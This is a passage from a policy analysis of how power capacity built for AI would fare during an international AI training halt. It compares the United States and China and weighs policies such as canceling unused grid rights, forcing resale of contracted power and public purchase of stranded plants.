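China builds much of its power capacity for its whole economy, so a training halt would not stop construction. After five years, it could have far more power available to AI companies, even though nobody had reserved it for them. The United States would also have kept adding plants for other users, but more slowly, and its developers would have canceled many of the plants they had planned for AI.

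A shortage of chips would limit the advantage China gets from its surplus power. If training restarted on present trends, China would be short of chips because of export controls, and the United States would be short of power. If a halt lasted long enough for China to build a competitive chip industry, its surplus power would become much more valuable. A treaty requiring chip production to be monitored in both countries would largely prevent this.

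This gives the American government a strategic reason to pay for some reserve capacity, particularly if it doubted that China would keep an agreement. But a reserve would let American companies resume training quickly, and Chinese officials could see it as preparation to break the agreement. Inspectors could reduce that suspicion by checking that the empty buildings contained no chips.

### Policies that would change the result

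Governments disagree about whether they want a fast restart, and so do supporters of a halt. People who want time to solve safety problems would prefer AI companies to resume training slowly, while a government worried about foreign rivals would want the option of resuming quickly. Several policies could make a restart faster or slower.

A state could bar AI companies from holding capacity in reserve by canceling grid rights that a data center left unused for a year or two. That would free the capacity for factories and housing, and AI companies would have to rejoin the queue. Cancellation would also end the minimum bills on that capacity, so the state would need to keep the exit fee in force or make ratepayers cover the lost revenue until the utility found another customer. In an area with no other large customers, the rule would slow AI's return but leave the wires idle.

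Regulators could order AI companies to offer unused contracted power to others. The length of the sale would matter more than the order itself, because companies would mostly resell the power anyway, but on short contracts that let them take it back. Requiring ten-year sales would commit the power to other users and give a new factory some confidence in its supply. It would probably also lower the price AI companies received, since the buyer, not the AI company, would gain if electricity prices later rose.

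**Public purchase.** A government could buy unfinished or stranded plants and decide later who could use them. At the price of Duke Energy's 2004 sale, about $90 per kilowatt, 10 GW would cost $900 million. Keeping it available would cost $450 million a year, so upkeep would exceed the purchase price after two years. Prices today would probably be higher unless a halt caused a similar collapse. A public owner could run the plants to supply all customers, close older plants, and sign only short contracts with AI companies. But if developers expected a government to buy their failed projects, they would have less reason to stop building when a halt looked likely.

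None of these policies would control the restart as tightly as limits on chips would. Electricity has many legitimate buyers, and a government can't tell from a power contract alone whether the customer plans to train a new model. The government could delay new data centers by withholding grid connections, but companies could still switch existing ones from inference to training within days unless inspectors were monitoring the chips.
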